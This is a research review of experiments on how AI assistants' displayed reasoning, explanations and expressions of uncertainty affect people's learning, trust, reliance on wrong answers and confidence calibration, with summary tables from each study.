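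All three groups got faster between the first and last phases. People who never had help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with cheap help displacing practice. However, even the gap between cheap help and none was significant only by a lenient standard, and the three groups placed objects equally accurately at the end. The help came with no reasoning, so people had nothing to study except the position itself, which makes this a fairly pure case of offloading. People with help improved less than those without it, but they did not lose skill.

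Maier and colleagues tried two other methods with 704 people in the UK, who practised ten fraction problems and then did six alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only if someone explicitly asked. After each problem, some participants read short feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, 5 if the assistant had given them an intermediate result and 1 if it had given them the complete answer. One group got both the feedback and the points.

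| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Solved in practice | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the answer to a given problem, mainly by reducing repeated requests. After asking for one answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. People who got feedback also scored about 5 percentage points higher when working without the assistant, or a third of one question out of six. That result was only just significant on a one-sided test, so it needs replicating. A points incentive reduced overall use of the assistant but didn't improve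 scores.

The feedback group did as well as people who had practised without an assistant, so feedback only made up for the small loss from using one. That loss may not have been real, because people with only the assistant scored 3 points below people without one, and the difference wasn't significant. Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less harm than the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. Another difference that may matter as much is that Maier and colleagues' participants knew from the start that they would be tested without the assistant.

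The study also offers evidence on the sceptic's worry about trust. People who trusted AI more didn't ask for answers significantly more often, but people who were less sure of their own ability did, and so did people who enjoy thinking less. People may hand work to AI more out of self-doubt than out of trust in it.

Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried to make people plan before asking AI for help. They had 297 workers write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working. For the first brief, half of them had to go through two panels before the AI wrote a draft. One panel had questions about the brief's content, audience and purpose, and the other suggested ways to structure the analysis and points to consider. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

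An AI judge scored the planners' first briefs 0.09 points higher than the others' on a scale from 1 to 4, and people who rated a sample of the briefs scored them 0.44 points higher. Most of the advantage remained in the second brief, and the planners also gave the AI clearer instructions. They had spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and found the AI less helpful.

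Everyone still had the AI for the second brief, so this was assisted performance too. It shows that people can usefully learn to direct an assistant better, but not that they can write or reason better without one. The only unassisted measure came three days later, when the researchers asked people what each brief had been about. For the first brief, 65% of the planners could name a topic, compared with 46% of those who had used an ordinary chatbot. Only 159 people answered, and a topic is not much to remember, but it is striking that more than half of the ordinary chatbot users who answered couldn't name one.

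### Calculators and colonoscopies

Calculators are the best-studied earlier case of concern about offloading. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses of classroom research, with 79 and 54 studies, in which calculators improved students' computation and problem solving. Many of the studies in the older analysis (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) didn't allow calculators in the final test, so the benefit extended to unassisted work. The exception was the fourth grade, where average students who had used calculators did slightly worse at computation. Children of that age are still learning arithmetic, which is the skill the calculator takes over.

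*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, was less positive. It found that calculators helped most with computation, especially when students could also use them in the test, and found little support for gains in understanding.

Calculators show no working, but they mostly did students no harm, because teachers kept teaching the methods and the calculator only saved time. An AI assistant can supply the method as well. Margondai and colleagues similarly note that earlier tools took over storage and calculation while people still composed their own thoughts. They call the idea that AI will therefore do more harm a hypothesis with limited support. That seems fair, though their review of the evidence on AI omits the Turkish result, which deserves more weight.

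Losing an existing skill differs from failing to gain one, and most of the evidence for such loss comes from medicine. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

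A fall of a fifth in three months would be alarming if the tool caused it, but the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so the patients may have differed. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists*, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a change in the mix of patients can greatly affect detection, though the fall persisted after adjustment for age and sex. Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues also note that the doctors didn't find significantly fewer adenomas per procedure, which is odd if they had become worse at finding them.

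Other colonoscopy research suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's result a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with the tool did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. AI may help beginners learn what to look for and make experts less attentive, but that is a guess because the studies are so small.

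### Two comparison groups

None of these experiments varied whether the assistant displayed its reasoning, so nobody knows how much displaying it would reduce or increase the loss. Finding out would require an experiment with three groups. Suppose people practise a set of problems and then take a test alone, and those who practised without an assistant score 70%, those whose assistant gave only answers score 55%, and those whose assistant also displayed its reasoning score 62%.

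A company deciding whether to display the assistant's reasoning would compare 62% with the display to 55% without it, and rightly conclude that the display helps people learn. For a teacher deciding whether to allow the assistant in class, the relevant comparison is 62% with 70% for no assistant, which is a good reason to keep it out. The headline "displayed reasoning improves learning" would mislead the teacher because it leaves out the comparison with no assistant.

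Two experiments show how easily leaving out a no-assistant group can mislead. If Bastani and colleagues had left out the students with textbooks, their hint-giving tutor would have looked like a way to raise exam results, when it only avoided lowering them. Without their no-assistant group, Maier and colleagues could have reported that feedback on offloading improves how well people do fractions.

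In these experiments, the people without an assistant practised because a teacher had assigned the work or a researcher was paying them. The comparison is fair for students with homework, but not for someone who would otherwise have dropped the question. The hopeful argument holds only if users gain more from seeing the reasoning than they lose by delegating the work, and comparing two versions of an assistant can't show whether this is true.

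## How visible reasoning affects trust and reliance

Researchers have tested the effect of visible reasoning on trust more directly than its effect on learning, by giving people reasoning traces, summaries and explanations and recording what they did next. People tend to report slightly more trust when they see these displays. Whether they also accept more wrong answers depends on what the display contains and what they already know.

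### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs". Reliance is what people do with the advice, such as whether they change their answer to match it. Trust and reliance can differ. Someone may distrust an assistant but copy its answer anyway because they have no idea of their own, and someone who generally trusts it may overrule it on a subject they know well.

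Appropriate reliance means accepting the assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets eight out of ten questions right. Cleo accepts all ten answers and gets eight right. Omar accepts seven of the right answers and rejects the other three answers, including both wrong ones. He works those three out himself and gets two right, so he ends up with nine right by relying on the assistant less than Cleo did but more appropriately.

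A rise in trust or agreement can't show whether seeing an assistant's reasoning helped people. Researchers also need to know how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the reasoning has persuaded them, but if they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the reasoning has helped them judge the answers.

### More trust, no better scores

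In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 559 people in the US solved ten LSAT-style problems next to a chat window and had to send the assistant at least one message about each. One group saw only the assistant's answer, one saw a full reasoning trace, and one saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. The researchers chose problems on which the assistant was right half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored 5 out of 10.

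| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of that number | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting it seemed, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

The cleanest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because GPT-5 produced both. The summary raised trust by about 0.2 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, and made no difference to scores. This is roughly what the sceptic predicts, and the big companies use this kind of display.

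The result for full traces is harder to interpret. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's raw trace, so they used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, for that group. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but they may write differently and respond differently to follow-up questions. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer, which the researchers intended as a chance to think first. They argue that this should have helped people, so the true harm from full traces may be larger. But the button may also have led some people to guess the answer from a long trace they hadn't followed. The full-trace group did worse, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button.

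People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated itself the most only because it solved fewer problems. Neither display made people noticeably more confident, but neither alerted them to their mistakes. All three groups had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50% sure" every time.

The researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described taking their answers mainly from it. Another 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and then compared it with the assistant's reasoning, the use optimists hope for. One of them wrote, "If I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer." The differences between the groups are small, and similar people may use any display in similar ways.

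Participants in the experiment never worked on problems without the assistant, either before or after using it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the displays taught them anything, as the researchers acknowledge, or whether they did better with the assistant than they would have alone.

### Accepting wrong answers

Palod and colleagues measured reliance on wrong answers separately. They recruited 125 high school graduates, 25 for each kind of display, and showed each participant eight DeepSeek R1 answers to questions from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems, so they had to judge from what was on the screen. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

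The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

People who saw the full trace accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Given 100 of each, they would accept 129 answers, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 54/129, or 41.9%. The table gives the results for all five displays.

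| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

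(The correct-judgment figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text has slightly different ones, which don't quite fit the other columns.)

The paper's introduction claims that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in its results false trust was highest with no explanation. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest in a footnote that people who saw only the answer didn't know enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is probably true but is a reason to show the trace.

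One-sided explanations seem to make people more likely to accept wrong answers than two-sided ones do. Researchers told a model to explain why each answer was correct, whether or not it was, and people who read these explanations accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times those of people who saw arguments on both sides, a statistically significant difference.

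People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, but the evidence that this display works better than the others is weak. They were significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the answer, but no more accurate than people who saw the trace. They accepted 47% of wrong answers, against 54% for people who saw the trace, and that gap could easily be chance. With 25 people per display, each acceptance rate is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Guessing would have got half the judgments right, so no display helped very much.

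The paper gives an example of a two-sided explanation for an integral that R1 solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that a solver could have made but R1 didn't, such as forgetting to halve the result after using a symmetry. A reader who knows some calculus can check for these mistakes, while other readers may just become more suspicious. The people who saw two-sided explanations didn't become suspicious of everything, because they accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation.

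### When the user knows something the assistant doesn't

People often know things that an assistant can't, as a recruiter does after meeting a candidate. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates. For the first 20, they saw scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others in the hidden formula that determined who should be hired.

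Participants decided alone whether to hire each candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. The researchers told them that the model was not given the personality score. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. The table shows the results in percent, except for the last row, which is in percentage points.

| Final decisions | No reasoning shown | One reason shown | Three reasons shown |
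|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreed with the AI, person had extra information | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The paper calls agreement with the AI "trust", but this report calls it reliance. When people had important information that the AI lacked, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by about 4 percentage points, or one more candidate in 25. The amount of reasoning shown made little difference.

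People who saw reasoning also gained less from the extra information, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. I think this is partly right, but the smaller gain overstates how much crowding out occurred.

The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment. The reasoning had also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually a good idea, so part of the smaller gain reflects a better start. The extra agreement in the second half is more worrying, because participants knew that the AI was missing the most important score.

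Participants saw text that a model had written from Gemini's long reasoning, rather than the raw trace. The researchers asked the model for three reasons that supported the final decision, written in the first person as if the writer were still working it out. The shorter version kept one of these reasons. In the paper's example, the reason given against a candidate with little education is that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and more education. Neither version contains any doubt or failed attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided explanations that sound like thinking than about raw traces, and it is consistent with the poor results for one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study.

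The design could also have shown whether people learned anything, because every participant first decided on each candidate without help. If the reasoning had taught people to read the past decisions better, these first decisions would have improved over time, but the paper analyses only the final decisions.

### Which flaws people notice

To rely on an assistant sensibly, users need to notice when its reasoning is bad. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers a picture, a short scenario, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Each person saw one case. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, for most cases, introduced one kind of flaw by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or making up a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement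 with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People usually noticed contradictions and invented details, and they trusted the system about a point less when its reasoning contained them. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. When steps were missing, 39% reported an error, and some of them would have reported one in sound reasoning too.

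Missing steps are also the most common flaw in practice. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade the reasoning of six models on similar cases, it found missing steps in roughly 56–68% of the texts. Some may be harmless, because a writer can leave out what every reader knows. But missing steps harm learners most, because learners are the least able to fill them in and the least likely to notice them.

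People who missed a flaw in the reasoning rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning, while people who caught a flaw rated it at 1.99. Park and colleagues also found that trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82), and they conclude that people often trust a system because they like its verdict. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each person rated only one case and answered the question about errors first, so reporting an error may have lowered the later ratings. The question also prompts people to look for errors, so ordinary users probably notice fewer. A confident tone made participants notice fewer errors but didn't change their trust.

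### Displays that make errors easier to find

If people miss errors because long text is hard to check, a better layout should help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) with 125 undergraduates, who each judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The others got the same steps as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram. These three versions kept the problem on screen, listed its key numbers, gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps.

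| Version | Judged the solution correctly | Named the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results means little, because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. Part of the interactive versions' effect may have been to make people more willing to say "wrong". Naming the wrong step is a much better test, and people who saw the diagram scored 19 points higher on it than people who saw ordinary text. The paper gives an identical test statistic for three different outcomes, so at least two of them are probably misprints. The differences in time weren't significant, but people didn't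 need longer to do better.

*ReTrace* reports a similar benefit for much longer texts. Its 18 participants described the model's strategy more accurately, and with less perceived effort, when they used its diagrams of reasoning traces than when they read the raw text. Understanding what a model did is only a step towards checking it.

More structure in the reasoning doesn't always help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for GPT-5's written reasoning. Fifty people judged versions with and without planted errors, rated how much they would rely on each format, and chose a favourite.

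| Format | Favourite of | Located the planted error | Saw an error in sound reasoning | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
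| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors, and plain steps were the best. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display to build. The exact order of the formats is much less certain, because each percentage rests on few judgments. For example, 7.7% and 20.8% would match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Each person also saw all six versions of the same problem, so a planted error could stand out by comparison with the others, which wouldn't happen for a user who sees only one display.

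Lim and colleagues' results don't really contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who made the same steps easier to follow. Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, and a plan or template gives the reader more text to connect to the answer. Breaking a solution into parts probably helps only if it makes the parts easier to check.

### Why people accept reasoning they haven't checked

Researchers offer two main explanations for these results. One is fluency, the ease with which people process information. People can't observe their own understanding directly, so they use ease of reading as a clue, and a smooth explanation makes them feel they understand.

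Fernandes and colleagues favour this explanation. In their data, people who found the assistant more enjoyable and interesting overestimated their scores more, even after adjusting for trust. Trust no longer predicted overestimation after adjusting for enjoyment. This is weak support because participants gave both ratings at the end of the session, the ratings were strongly correlated (0.65), and people who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the assistant more as a result.

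Palod and colleagues' data fit the fluency explanation better, because feeling helped by a trace predicted whether people would accept an answer but not whether the answer was right. When people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those were wrong. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted only 36%, and their judgments were more often correct (67%, compared with 56%).

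Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment raw traces were harder to read than summaries but raised trust about as much. Perhaps showing a lot of working makes an assistant seem careful. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even explanations without real content influenced people's trust.

The other explanation, which several of these papers credit to Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), is that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, so people will check only if checking is much easier than doing the task themselves and worth the trouble. Anyone who knows division can confirm in seconds that 21 divides both 1071 and 462. Confirming each step of an integral takes nearly as much skill as solving it, so most people will accept the answer or guess.

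The effort of checking explains much of the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues made checking easier, people located more errors. A contradiction is visible on the page, but finding a missing step requires rebuilding the argument, and people in Park and colleagues' study noticed far fewer missing steps than contradictions. About 10% of the full-trace group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment described the trace as a burden, and one asked the assistant to "dumb it down".

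Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless count their results against the cost-benefit explanation. They take it to predict that long, effortful explanations reduce overreliance, but their full-trace group did worst. Lim and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. That reading follows more naturally from the idea of weighing effort against benefit, and it implies that people should leave a long trace mostly unchecked, which is close to what happened.

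The two explanations suggest different designs. If fluency is the problem, companies should make the text less polished, and Fernandes and colleagues recommend removing rhetorical flourishes and touches that make the model sound human. If the effort of checking is the problem, companies should make the reasoning clearer. But clearer reasoning could both make errors easier to find and make readers feel that they needn't look for them. Companies would have to measure how often people accept wrong answers to find out which effect is larger.

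The effect of seeing an AI's reasoning also depends on what users already know. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. People who said they knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, 79% with a summary, and 64% with a full trace. People who said they couldn't solve the problem did better with a trace (59%) than with the answer alone (47%). Some of these figures rest on few judgments, but they resemble the finding that worked examples help beginners and hinder people who already know the method.

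### When more trust is warranted

Whether users should trust an assistant more depends partly on what information it has. In the hiring experiment, extra agreement with the AI helped when it had the same information as the participants, and was a problem only when it lacked something they knew.

Whether greater reliance helps users also depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose someone accepts 80% of an assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, and works out the rest alone, getting 60% right. A new display makes them accept 90%, still without distinguishing right from wrong. Their overall success rate rises from 88% to about 92% if the assistant is right 95% of the time, but falls from 52% to 51% if it is right half the time.

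Palod et al. and Fernandes et al. both arranged for the AI to be wrong half the time. This is a sensible way to study how people handle errors, since a nearly perfect assistant would make few. But it makes blind trust look more harmful than it would be with a current assistant on everyday questions. The table shows how many mistakes of each kind people would make if they accepted answers at the rates Palod et al. measured, but the assistant was right on 950 out of 1,000 questions.

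| Display | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 376 | 27 |
| Full trace | 238 | 27 |
| Argument for the answer | 247 | 29 |
| Arguments for and against | 307 | 23 |

With such an assistant, too little trust would cause most of the mistakes. Showing people arguments for and against an answer instead of the trace would lead them to accept about four fewer wrong answers but reject about 70 more right ones. That would be worth it only if accepting a wrong answer did around 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation. The calculation is only an illustration, because the differences between displays are uncertain and people would accept more answers once they saw how often the assistant was right.

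The strongest objection to trusting an assistant because of its good record is that its errors cluster on hard questions. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time on the questions someone most needs help with. Correct answers to easy questions could lead that person to stop checking before they reach the hard ones. A good overall record justifies trusting the next answer only if the next question is like the earlier ones.

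Visible reasoning can help users judge whether an answer is right if the reasoning looks different when the answer is wrong and users can see the difference. The evidence that current displays meet these conditions is modest. In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised correct judgments from 53% to about 60%. An explanation written to defend an answer will look much the same whether or not the answer is right.

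Users might also get better over time at judging when to rely on the assistant, as they see how its reasoning tends to go wrong, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out. As a rough test, researchers could let people use an assistant with or without displayed reasoning for a few weeks, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers with no reasoning attached. If the people who had seen the reasoning were better at picking out the wrong answers, the display would have taught them when to rely on the assistant as well as making them trust it more.

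## Showing uncertainty and changes of mind

Some assistants state how sure they are, and some correct themselves in front of the user. This could help users judge the assistant's answer, or it could help them judge their own answers later, much as students might pick up the habit from a teacher who says "I think so, but let me check." Researchers have mostly studied the first effect.

### Judging the answer on the screen

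A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information people pick up from the text. The researchers showed people answers with explanations from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

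When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also thought the models were right much more often than the models were.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People's ratings closely followed the wording. Ratings also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

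When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were right. This was a simulation from existing data, but it suggests that honest wording would help. People's own answers didn't improve, though. A statement of doubt tells readers that an answer may be wrong but doesn't give them a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time.

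A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For some, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

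| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure"), people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that could be due to chance. People reported searching the internet themselves on 34% of the questions where the AI said "I'm not sure", compared with 23% of other questions, so the phrase seems to have worked partly by prompting them to search.

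The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group did about as well on the answers without the phrase (73.6%) as on those with it (75.7%). They may have become warier of the AI in general, which helps when it is wrong half the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, random doubt would mostly make people doubt right answers. People with no AI did at least as well as any group that had it.

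In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested expressions of doubt about displayed reasoning, which are closer to what users of current assistants see. They showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, each with a few sentences of sound or flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a statement of doubt, and some with neither.

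| Final sentence | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| Uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

Acceptance differed by 12 percentage points between the certain and the uncertain sentence, but by only 8 points between sound reasoning (94%) and flawed reasoning (86%). So one sentence with no information about the question affected acceptance about as much as the quality of the reasoning did. In the paper's example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the right answer, so anyone who rejected the answer because of the uncertain sentence made a mistake. Participants nevertheless said they valued such statements, and one wrote that they "allowed me to see how much I could trust the AI".

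This makes it important for the stated confidence to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current commercial models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. A user who takes "90% sure" at face value will therefore be misled mainly on hard questions.

More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily help. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on individual fragments of text, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the marks made it look as if someone had already checked the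 answer. "I'm not sure" had the opposite effect in the medical experiment.

### Contradictions and sources

An assistant can also reveal its unreliability by accident. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions and a fictional assistant's answers, which were again right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

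| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good display should, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

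Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. But the gap fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers usually notice contradictions.

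A contradiction in the displayed reasoning is an unintended signal of doubt, and it helps readers because they can check it. If a summary removes the contradiction but keeps the wrong answer, readers lose that signal. A stated confidence level could replace it only if the level is accurate.

### When the assistant's confidence rubs off

When people make decisions together, their stated confidence tends to converge, and earlier research found that this can persist when they go back to working alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether the same happens with an AI. In their study, 270 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and said how sure they were. Everyone judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 while seeing an AI's predictions and confidence, then another 40 alone.

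The AI was close to perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 80.4% and 80% of its predictions right. During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's average, and it moved only partway back once the AI was gone. Their accuracy, about 64% without the AI, didn't change.

Every participant saw the AI, so the experiment can't fully rule out that confidence settled with practice. But some people became more confident and others less, and feedback made a difference. Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. The confidence of those who got no feedback stayed closer to the AI's. Users of an assistant rarely find out promptly whether their own judgment was right, so they are more like the participants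 who got no feedback.

Whether moving towards the assistant's level of confidence helps users depends on their own accuracy. Suppose an assistant always says it is 80% sure, and four people each move halfway from their usual confidence to 80%.

| Person | Actually right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 64% | 90% | 85% | 26 points | 21 points |
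| Sam | 64% | 70% | 75% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Tess | 95% | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Uma | 78% | 60% | 70% | 18 points | 8 points |

Rosa and Uma improve, while Sam and Tess get worse. The assistant may be honest in reporting 80% confidence, but that figure reflects its own accuracy, not Sam's. His accuracy is closer to his original 70% than to 80%, so copying the assistant's figure fully would make his calibration worse.

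Like Sam, 194 of the 270 people in the experiment were overconfident in the last stage but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence would make their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the end this link had almost disappeared (0.03). The harm to any one person may be small. If Sam's confidence rose from 70% to 75%, his Brier score would worsen by less than 0.01, and if it rose to 80%, by about 0.02.

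Li and colleagues suggest that an overconfident user might benefit from an assistant that expresses less confidence. But an assistant that adjusted its stated confidence to correct the user would no longer be honestly reporting how confident it is in its answers. Telling users how often they have been right would avoid this problem, and the feedback results suggest that it works.

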